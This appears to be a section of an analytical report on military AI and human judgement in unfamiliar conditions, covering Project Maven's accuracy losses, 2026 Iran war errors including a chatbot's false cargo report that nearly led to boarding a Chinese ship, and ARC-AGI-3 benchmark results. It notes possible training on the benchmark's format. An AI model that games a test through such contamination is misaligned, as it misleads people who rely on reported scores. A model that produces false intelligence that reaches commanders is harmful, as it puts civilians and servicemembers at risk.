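### The Air Force's confident recogniser

A US Air Force experiment with a target-recognition program produced the most quoted figures on a recogniser's overconfidence. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports 2021 remarks about the experiment by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official. The program did well in perfect conditions. It first worked with slanting views of a single surface-to-surface missile. The testers then switched to a different sensor to look for several missiles from almost directly above.

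The system's accuracy was then "maybe about 25 percent", Simpson said, although its confidence score was 90%. No one acted on its answers, since this was a test. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and thought the Air Force should continue its work on target recognition.

The figures come from one official's spoken summary. He did not say how many pictures the testers used or whether a wrong answer meant a missed missile, a false alarm or a missile identified as the wrong type. A later account in Air Force Times says the 25% came from "real conditions", but the original report describes a test. The numbers are best treated as a plausible anecdote, although Shaya's better-documented tests with radar pictures also found low accuracy at unfamiliar viewing angles.

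The new pictures were an input shift, but the sensor, viewing angle and number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show which change made performance worse.

The false confidence could matter more to a commander than the low accuracy. He would expect about 100 errors in 1,000 answers with a stated confidence of 90%, but would get 750. Sending every answer with a stated confidence below 70% to an analyst would catch few of these errors if the program was as confident as Simpson reported. Engineers could have corrected the stated confidence with labelled pictures from the new sensor, but such pictures are scarce for the targets that matter. According to the 2021 report, pedestrians are easier to photograph from every angle than Chinese or Russian missiles.

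### Project Maven in the snow

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video with software, because its analysts could not keep up with the footage. At first it used the software mostly over Iraq, Somalia and Afghanistan. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* says the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began.

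Accuracy fell when the landscape changed. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China that it dropped to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was largely green and the objects were different. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms could not recognise tanks or other objects in the snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, which made them useless for assessing damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

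American staff responded by collecting more satellite pictures, including images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv. They telephoned Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms and retrained the software overnight, according to *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The scores recovered, though Manson says this took time. An army has the fewest pictures of the new conditions in the first days of a war, which may also be when it most needs the software.

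The best-known comparison with people dates from 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* reports, citing Bloomberg, that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and 30% in snow. A second account, *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, gives the same 84% and 60% but applies them to objects in general, and says the people were analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

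These figures show a clear human lead on the task as a whole, but they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar conditions because neither account gives a score for people in snow. Both report a single success rate, so a reader can't tell how often people or the algorithms mistook a tractor for a tank. Manson adds that Maven's developers struggled to judge their algorithms at first because they had no human baseline.

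The developers also objected that software can search far more ground than people. If 1,000 tanks were spread evenly over a region and analysts had time to look at a fifth of the pictures, they would find 168 tanks at 84% accuracy. Software that searched every picture would find 600 at 60% accuracy and 300 at 30%. In snow, analysts would do better than the software only if they could look at more than about 36% of the pictures, assuming snow did not affect their accuracy. This comparison leaves out false alarms, which the analysts would have to check one by one.

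Snow and greenery change the images the software receives, and Maven's recovery shows that new pictures can restore much of the lost performance. A tank without its turret is a different problem if the software's only category is "tank". Damage assessment has to establish whether the vehicle can still fight, and a model that was never trained to do this may count a wreck as a target.

### Newer results

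The 2024 scores are out of date because developers have since retrained and replaced the models. Newer public information is mostly about speed and use. In May 2025, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, announced that Maven had 20,000 active users and had substantially shortened target selection, according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025). The agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says Maven has helped with several goals, including improving accuracy "to meet or exceed human" performance. This is a claim by the software's owner, and testing it would require scores for people and software on the same unfamiliar pictures.

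Manson reports that the Pentagon began a large effort in 2023 to collect pictures of Chinese vessels. By the summer of 2025, it could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. Despite an enormous amount of data, the algorithm was still less accurate than anyone wanted. On a boat with a single camera, one drop of ocean spray could interrupt the tracking. Manson also reports that automatic target recognition on drones "has not been successful", partly because the algorithms arrived late and were hard to fit to many kinds of drone.

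Planners said they would accept more errors at sea than on land. In wartime, they might declare an area of ocean hostile after giving civilian ships time to leave, then use software that could detect vessels but not identify them. Instead of identifying each vessel, they would assume that any still there was hostile. That assumption would be wrong if a fishing boat had missed the warning or an American ship entered the area.

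In Ukraine, where both sides use drones on a huge scale, Ukrainian drone companies say they always leave the final decision to strike to a human operator to protect civilians, according to the 2026 account in Air Force Times. This policy reflects how the companies see the risk, but it doesn't measure how accurate their software is.

### Why the cases cannot give a failure rate

Failures become public more easily than successes. Armed forces hold an inquiry and newspapers report it when a battery shoots down a friendly aircraft, but not when it correctly ignores one. Successes get less attention even when they occur in the same events as failures. In Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. The Truman's group shot down two real cruise missiles and two drones around the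 time of the Gettysburg's mistake, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

Secrecy hides some failures as well. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions about the Gettysburg. The military's first announcement mentioned only the lost jet, and the near miss appeared in the Navy's account a year later. Recognition software can also fail unnoticed, because a tank it overlooks in the snow leaves no wreckage to prompt an investigation. The published cases could therefore make these systems look either worse or better than they are.

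Patriot is the only one of the five systems for which the public record gives both the number of mistakes and the number of occasions on which it could have made them, but the evidence is still thin. The 11 engagements all came from one campaign with the same faulty IFF equipment, so they are not a random sample. Even if they were, the true share of friendly targets could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 52%. It is also unknown whether crews making every identification themselves would have shot down fewer aircraft or let more missiles through, because nobody can rerun the campaign to find out.

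## What did the 2026 war with Iran show about machine and human assessments?

The United States and Israel started a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. The armed forces have not published how many of their assessments were right, so this war cannot provide a failure rate either. But reporters have examined three mistakes in some detail. On the first day, American missiles destroyed a girls' school. On the second day, a drone that no sensor had detected killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. Later that spring, a chatbot's error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

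Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials who spoke to a few newsrooms, mainly Bloomberg, CNN and the Associated Press. Other outlets repeated their reports, so several articles that seem to confirm each other may draw on the same three or four people.

### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, by Bloomberg reporters in the Los Angeles Times, puts the number of dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Amnesty International put the toll at 156, including 120 children (SAN, *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*).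 Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people died. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets, but nobody seems to have reconciled the totals.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Just Security reports that a video from the same day shows a Tomahawk hitting the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, and that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had concluded within two weeks that the United States was responsible. President Donald Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, and in July said that nobody might ever be able to say what had happened.

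Satellite pictures show that the school was still part of the military compound in 2013. A fence and a separate entrance had appeared by 2016, and the walls between the two sites seem to have been complete by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had an official website, according to Reuters (2026).

Only unnamed officials have described how American intelligence handled these changes. In 2019, an analyst noticed them and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years without updating the database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The New York Times had earlier reported that targeting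 staff were using seven-year-old imagery, about 28 times older than the 2015 collateral damage instruction generally allows, although the military has since revised the instruction.

Old records are risky even if any one building rarely changes use. If 1% of fixed sites changed use each year, about 7% of the records would be wrong after seven years, or 68 in a list of 1,000. Most of those sites would not have become schools, but a commander could estimate beforehand how many records of a given age would be wrong.

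The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entries. It also holds the no-strike lists of protected sites, so comparing a target with those lists would only check one part of the database against another. A collateral damage estimate might not have helped either, because it assesses the risk to civilians and protected buildings around a military target, and the record listed the school itself as military.

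Every target passes through several stages of assessment, traditionally involving intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Additional reviewers make this process much safer only if they use different evidence. Five reviewers who each missed a mislabelled site 20% of the time, independently of one another, would all miss it about once in 3,100 cases. But if all five read the same false record and nobody looked at a new picture, the last four would add almost nothing.

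### Unheeded warnings and reliance on Maven

CNN reported in July, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the Pentagon's target-development platform had flagged records on Iranian targets as years out of date and in need of another check. Senior commanders approved strikes anyway, and two of the three sources gave "expediency" as the reason. Aydogan adds that analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening sites first. Updating in that order helps to find missile launchers, which move, but it leaves buildings that civilians may have taken over with the oldest records.

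CNN's sources did not say how many targets carried a warning. If 600 of the first 1,000 did, and checking each against a recent commercial satellite image took half an hour, the checks would have taken 300 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 25 analysts. A full update takes far longer. Starting in 2017, American intelligence staff took more than a year to update the critical information on several thousand targets in North Korea.

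The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that this demand had shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff used to spend hours preparing target lists. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of that work in several minutes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs.

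Maven's image recognition had struggled with snow in Ukraine, but the problem the officials described in 2026 was that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in them, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

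CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are hard to reconcile. If the target-development platform was already showing warnings, staff had less reason to rely on Maven to provide them. The people who saw the warnings may not have been the ones who trusted Maven, or the warnings may not have carried over from one program to the other.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But the false label on the school was years older than Claude, and Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* notes there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. The officials say the site was entered into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility and became one of the recommended targets for the first day. On this account, the software helped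 turn an old error that it had not created into a current recommendation.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, cutting the combined staff of several by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of a decision not to involve them in planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

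By contrast, Albergotti (2026) argues in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that analysts missed subtle changes in satellite pictures, and that AI would have been unlikely to make the same error because a simple internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible, although someone would still have had to tell the software to search. However, he was writing in March, before Bloomberg reported that an analyst had noticed the changes. If the report is right, a person did the hard part, recognising what the new walls meant, but the analyst's note then failed to transfer from one computer system to another.

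Palantir has since modified Maven. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the software now re-examines the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify the target, and has already caught some anomalies. Outsiders cannot judge how well this works without knowing how many targets it has checked, how many false alarms it has raised and how many errors it has missed. The check could have found the school if it had had access to the analyst's note or a recent picture. But commanders had reportedly passed over the earlier warnings, and they could also pass over warnings from the software.

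### The unpublished investigation

Investigators submitted their report on the school strike to Central Command in April, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. Democratic senators demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to withhold the report until after the midterm elections.

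The Pentagon had still not named the causes of the strike by 22 November, after the elections, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian article that draws on The Atlantic. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the investigation report to a committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon said in October that the investigation was still under way, so the 30 days might not start for some time.

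United Nations investigators found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. Iranian officials describe it as an act of terror against civilians, according to Tehran Times' *Ex-top aide urges Hegseth to quit over Iran war as Pentagon unravels*. The reports of an outdated record suggest instead that the strike was a mistake, though they come from the side that fired the missiles.

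### The Chinese ship

On 18 September, CNN reported that American forces had almost boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of a chatbot's mistake. All of CNN's sources were unnamed. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to its questions, and officials seem not to have confirmed or denied the story since.

Ynetnews gives the fullest retelling. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components linked to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

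Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that four people told CNN the military had begun to prepare an interception. Two said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and discovered the chatbot's error. They stopped the operation before anything happened at sea, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

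CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, so the error is hard to classify. The chatbot may have invented the components, or misread an ambiguous entry for equipment with both civilian and military uses, an entry that could also have misled a person. One source called the report "entirely false", which fits an invention better but does not settle the question.

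The second use of AI added no evidence to the claim, but it made the claim look like the work of the usual analysts and procedures. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries such components, and a chatbot wrongly reports them on one harmless ship in 1,000. Even if it never missed a real case, only about one in 11 of its reports would be right. An officer who assumes that standard intelligence reports are right nine times out of ten would be far too confident in this one if he did not know where it came from. (If the ship was already under suspicion for other reasons, the base rate would be higher and the gap smaller.)

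It is also unclear what prompted the closer look. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information on which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. The safeguards worked, though very late, if a routine check caught the error, but the next false report might get through if this one was caught only because a sceptical officer happened to ask.

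One of CNN's sources said that this was not an isolated case, and officials said that different units use different AI tools, with no single standard for checking the output. More than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service, and had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. If one prompt in a million led to an error this serious, there would already have been tens of such errors.

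The source who called the report "entirely false" also said that it "almost started a war". A boarding would very likely have caused a diplomatic crisis, but saying that China would have responded with force means guessing its government's intentions, and the source gave no public evidence for that guess.

### The drone at Port Shuaiba

Planners had judged Port Shuaiba in Kuwait an unlikely target before the drone attack on 1 March. That morning, staff gave the soldiers the all-clear shortly before the drone arrived. None of the published accounts mentions AI in the planners' forecast, so the forecast is an example of how people assess an adversary's intentions without AI.

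Before the war, commanders spread out the forces that Iran might attack, moving an operations centre from Camp Arifjan, an army base, to the commercial port. A heavily redacted Army investigation report found that planners had expected the location itself to deter an attack, according to *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Straits Times. An ABC News account carried by the radio station KJLH says planners thought Iran would not target the port because it was close to Kuwait City and an important petroleum hub.

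Soldiers at the port dispute that the threat was low. Some told CBS News that before the war they had seen American intelligence placing the site on an Iranian target list (*Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*). One soldier told the Army's investigators that a briefing had described the threat as "pretty low", while another reported never receiving a threat briefing. The investigation concluded that the Army had made every effort to prevent deaths, and its public parts recommended no disciplinary action. The intelligence that the soldiers say they saw is not public.

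The attack alone does not prove the forecast was unreasonable. Iran launched hundreds of ballistic missiles and thousands of drones, and a barrage of that size will probably hit some unlikely targets. But if the soldiers are right about the target list, the planners had specific evidence against their forecast. Moving the headquarters may also have made the forecast out of date. A commercial port is worth more to an attacker once an American command post is inside it, so the port's peaceful past would have been a poor guide to its risk.

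The soldiers had been in bunkers since an alarm at seven in the morning. At about 9.38 a loudspeaker announced the all-clear, and they took off their helmets and other protective gear. About 20 minutes later the drone hit the roof of the command post. Radar had not detected it, and no new alarm had sounded. Survivors recalled hearing a strange sound for about ten seconds before the explosion.

The Army has not explained publicly how staff decided to give the all-clear, but a clear radar screen is reassuring only if the radar would detect an incoming drone. Suppose there is a 20% chance that another drone will arrive in the next half hour. If the sensors detect 95% of such drones early enough, a clear screen lowers the chance to about 1%. If they detect half, the chance falls only to 11%, and if they cannot detect this type at all, it stays at 20%. The Gettysburg's crew had a similar problem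 with missing IFF replies, since they did not know how often their equipment was failing.

Military briefers told the families of the dead that the drone had used new technology that was "undetectable" at the time, according to Anews' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026). The drone, a jet-powered version of Iran's Shahed, dived vertically onto the building. However, Associated Press' *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* notes that Russia had used similar drones in Ukraine. The Atlantic had also reported that Pentagon leaders rejected repeated recommendations to send Ukrainian interceptor drones to bases in the Middle East.

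The drone's jet engine and steep dive may well have been new to the sensors in Kuwait, but drone attacks on American bases were a known danger. In January 2024, Iranian-backed militants had used a drone to kill three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. The only air defence near Port Shuaiba was a Patriot battery, which was poorly suited to shooting down drones.

### Would a slower human process have caught the errors?

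The answer depends on what went wrong in each case, and the public evidence supports some explanations better than others.

| | Minab school | Chinese ship | Port Shuaiba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Little, since buildings often change use | Unknown, because the cargo is not public | Disputed for the drone, little for the threat |
| Stale data | The main cause, according to several reports | None reported | Possible, if planners relied on the port's past |
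| Missing context | The analyst's note did not reach the target database | Readers did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo | Disputed: soldiers describe contrary intelligence |
| Haste | Reported by officials in the inquiry | Likely, since aircraft took off before anyone found the error | Little sign of it in the choice of site |
| Misplaced trust | In an old record and reportedly in Maven | In the chatbot and the report's format | In the port's location and perhaps in silent sensors |

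A slower process would probably have made little difference at Port Shuaiba. Planners chose the site during the build-up to the war, when they had time to consider objections. More time would have helped only if they had used it to weigh the contrary intelligence or to build better shelters. The soldiers' only warning of the drone was the sound of its engine, and they needed a faster one.

In Minab, a slow human process had failed long before the war. Reviewers looked at the building several times in the roughly nine years after the walls went up, but they didn't correct the record. The haste in February removed the remaining chances to notice the error. American doctrine includes an optional check, called target vetting, on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it on the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable".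 The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether Central Command did this check. An extra week would probably have saved the school if staff had spent it looking at new pictures, but not if they had reread the old record more carefully.

Delay also had a military disadvantage, because planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. But commanders could have postponed strikes on fixed buildings with old records, because a target such as a naval office in Minab would still have been there a few days later. They could have attacked the rest on schedule, including missile launchers that might have moved.

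People caught the error about the Chinese ship because they went back to the intelligence behind the report. They had time to do this because a cargo ship moves slowly and American forces could choose when to board it. A crew facing an incoming aircraft would have had minutes at most. A second chatbot reviewing the finished report would have been a weak substitute for the human check unless it also had the original manifest.

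## Do general-purpose AI models cope better with unfamiliar situations?

The chatbot that misjudged the Chinese ship could answer in its own words, without a fixed list of categories. Language models might therefore cope better than older software in new situations. Several scholars of war argue that such models still could not replace commanders, and some think no amount of data or computing power would change this.

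### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) starts from the economic idea that when one good becomes cheaper, the goods people use with it become more valuable, as cheap printers raise the demand for ink. Machine learning has made prediction cheaper, and has therefore raised the value of the data that make prediction possible and the judgement that determines what a prediction is for. An article from Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, lists action as the fourth component of a decision, alongside data, prediction and judgement.

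War may not provide good data or clear judgement. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore argue in their abstract, reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), that armed forces adopting AI will tend to become more complex in order to manage data and judgement, and that their enemies will try to attack both. They expect uncertainty, friction inside organisations and constant controversy rather than rapid wars between robots, and they think people will matter more than before.

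Prediction has clearly become cheaper, but the claim about data is less secure. In an earlier book, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argued that AI works best on "known knowns", where data are rich. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, they thought it unsuited to known or unknown unknowns. That fairly well describes a classifier trained for one task, but a general-purpose model has learned from text on a huge range of subjects and may need only a few observations to make sense of a new one.

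The claim about judgement could rest on the view that machines cannot make such judgements, or on the view that people should make them because people answer for the results. Against the first view, a model that has read a commander's orders and past decisions can at least predict how she would weigh the loss of some aircraft against a wider war, although the prediction is probably least reliable when the situation is unlike any she has faced. The second view does not depend on how good the machine is, so test scores cannot refute it.

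A September 2025 article in War on the Rocks takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that advanced AI should shape American command decisions even at the strategic level, although people often cannot understand its most decisive recommendations. However, a commander who cannot follow the reasoning behind a plan can trust it only because earlier advice from the same source worked, and there is hardly any earlier advice for rare crises.

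### Can a machine find a new explanation?

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, base their objection on the difference between induction and abduction. Induction generalises from past cases. If 990 of the last 1,000 night convoys were exercises, tonight's convoy is probably an exercise too. Abduction looks for an explanation that would make the evidence unsurprising. For example, if trucks leave in a hurry a few hours after the observing side raised its alert level, their commander's fear of an air raid would explain the rush. Petrov used abduction when he decided that a false alarm explained a warning of five missiles better than a nuclear war did.

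Hunter and Bowen argue that command requires abduction, that machine learning relies on induction, and that the two are not interchangeable. If they are right, AI has limited use in both tactical and strategic command, and more data or computing power will not change that.

Their description of command fits the convoy well but is less apt for routine decisions, such as checking a planned strike against a table of weapon effects. Their description of machine learning fits the training process, but how a model learned does not settle what it can do afterwards. A model trained on millions of written explanations may be able to write one that suits a new case, and only tests can show how often it succeeds.

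The journal received Hunter and Bowen's article in November 2022, at the start of the period in which language models became widely used. They equate machine learning with "narrow" AI in the abstract, and say in a note that general AI exists only in science fiction. Most of the software in their notes was built for a single task, such as chess, Go or aerial combat. In 2020, for instance, a program beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights. Hunter and Bowen note that Goldfarb and Lindsay doubted the value of this result, because a simpler threat fooled the program once it had become used to complex ones. This is a good example of brittleness, but it does not show that every kind of machine learning has the same limit.

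In another note, they call undecidability the biggest hurdle. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. They cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering can produce such problems, and war is presumably at least as complex. But people cannot solve undecidable problems in every case either, and many still play Magic well. A commander needs a good answer only to the case in front of her, which is a much lower standard.

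The argument also compares machines with commanders who find the right explanation. But the crew of the USS Vincennes decided that the blip on their screens was an attacking F-14, and they held on to that explanation while their own instruments showed otherwise. Even if command requires abduction, people may be bad at it under pressure.

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz made an older version of the objection, which Goldfarb and Lindsay quote at the start of their 2020 paper. He thought that no model could always support a commander, who would sooner or later have to fall back on innate talent, and that "talent and genius operate outside the rules". War does produce cases that no rule covers. But the objection also assumes that talented commanders handle those cases well. Kahneman and Klein found that intuition is reliable only where the environment is regular and feedback is good,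 so a commander's talent may fail in the same cases as the rules.

*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* illustrates the risk of generalising from past data with an apocryphal story about the Vietnam War. A group of people feed all their data into a computer and ask it when they will win. It produces a card that reads "You won in 1965." The data must have left out whatever kept the enemy fighting. A staff officer who relied on the same figures would have made the same mistake, so the story is as much a warning about choosing data as about machines.

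### Learning a game without instructions

Any fixed limit on what machines can do in new situations should show up when they have to learn something nobody has explained to them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the ARC Prize Foundation's test of this ability, which consists of 135 small games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven controls, including an undo key. Nobody tells the player the rules or how to win, so the player has to work out what each action does by trying it, guess the aim and plan how to reach it.

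The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that players need only basic ideas such as objects, gravity and the difference between inside and outside. They also tried to make each game different from the others. They checked whether one program could solve two games with no more than half the code of two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too alike.

The score rewards efficiency. If a person typically completes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is

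S = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, testers stop a model after five times the human number. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that completed only the first, as efficiently as a person, would score about 7%.

In March 2026, the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a later score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people, because it thought a model might need far more exploration than a person even when it solved a game. After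 Astra's results, it wrote that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

### How good are people at these games?

The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two members of the public completed each game, usually out of about ten who tried. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of 14 completed another. Altogether, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded, or 42%.

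Some players may have given up. Across all the games the foundation tested, half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players had at least 20. The pay was also modest, at $5 per completed game plus a fixed fee. A soldier whose life depended on the answer would presumably try harder, though fear might reduce the benefit.

The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by people who completed it, so it leaves out those who got stuck. Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, but in a different technical set-up from the one that produced the 62.7% result.

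### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

A harness is the software that passes the game's screens to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the foundation's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

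Some press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is the fair comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol had also scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own test, with retained reasoning and condensed conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but it discards a model's earlier reasoning, which an army would have no reason to do. The higher figure is therefore probably the more realistic measure of what Astra can do with these games in military use. The gap between the two figures also suggests that a model's performance could change drastically if a headquarters tested it in one set-up and used it in another.

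Help that people design for particular games is less dependable. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after working with three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another public game, but the score stayed at 0% on a different one.

### How new were the games to the models?

Practice on similar puzzles may explain part of the rise. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the games' format became public, so the company could have trained it on puzzles of the same type, although there is no proof that it did. The same is presumably true of Astra. The foundation already suspected that earlier versions of its test were in training data, because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct number codes for colours on one of them without being given those codes.

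Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found much smaller gains for Opus 5 than the ARC Prize Foundation had. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but it scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Greg Kamradt of the foundation replied that one weak result could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that the gains on Witness were broad, though small.

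Simple memorisation cannot explain the results, because the private games differ from the public ones and share few of their mechanics. In one experiment where Astra could write code, it played a maze game with guards. It began with a program for finding its way, added rules for combat, then modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. This looks much like forming and revising an explanation, which Hunter and Bowen thought machine learning could not do.

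The explanation that an alert had frightened the adversary's commander is a combination of familiar ideas, so Astra's reasoning could still count as abduction even if it only recombined familiar ideas such as walls and guards. Anyone who thinks abduction requires something more would have to show that commanders need it too, and that they have it.

### Forecasting wars

Forecasting real events is closer to a commander's problem than solving coloured-grid puzzles. A fair comparison between a model and skilled forecasters, such as the best performers in Tetlock's tournament, needs questions about events that happen after the model's training has ended, because the answers to earlier questions may be in its training data. The model and the forecasters also need the same information on the same date, and the model should not see the people's forecasts.

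An average score from such a contest can still mislead a warning desk. Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose forecasters answer 100 questions about whether various border crises will turn into wars within a month, and one of them does.

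Suppose one of 100 crises becomes a war. A forecaster who gives a probability of 1% every time scores 0.0099. Another, who gives 60% for the crisis that becomes a war and 10% for each of the others, scores 0.0115, which is worse, despite having rated war likely in the right case. But suppose again that dispersing aircraft means a loss of 20 and having them destroyed on the ground means a loss of 100, so dispersal is worthwhile when the chance of attack is above 20%. Over the 100 crises, a commander who followed the first forecaster would never disperse the aircraft and would lose 100, while one who followed the second would disperse them once and lose 20.

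A commander would need to know how models and people each did on the questions where a war broke out, and how many false alarms each raised, regardless of which had the better average. If one crisis in 100 becomes a war, a comparison based on 50 wars would take about 5,000 questions. Questions can test foresight of an unprecedented event only if someone thinks to ask about it. Testers could instead ask models and people to list what might happen next in a developing crisis, then check whether either list included the eventual outcome.

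### Planning against the clock

The U.S. Air Force's DASH experiments tested software that companies had built for a defined planning task. In DASH-2, the software chose aircraft and weapons for a set of targets. The Air Force reported that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, after two weeks of development. These results are better evidence of how well machines can plan than of how widely one model can adapt.

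Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind the experiment, complained that some of the software's plans would not work. It proposed infrared-guided weapons regardless of the weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example of using one on a cloudy day. He concluded that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

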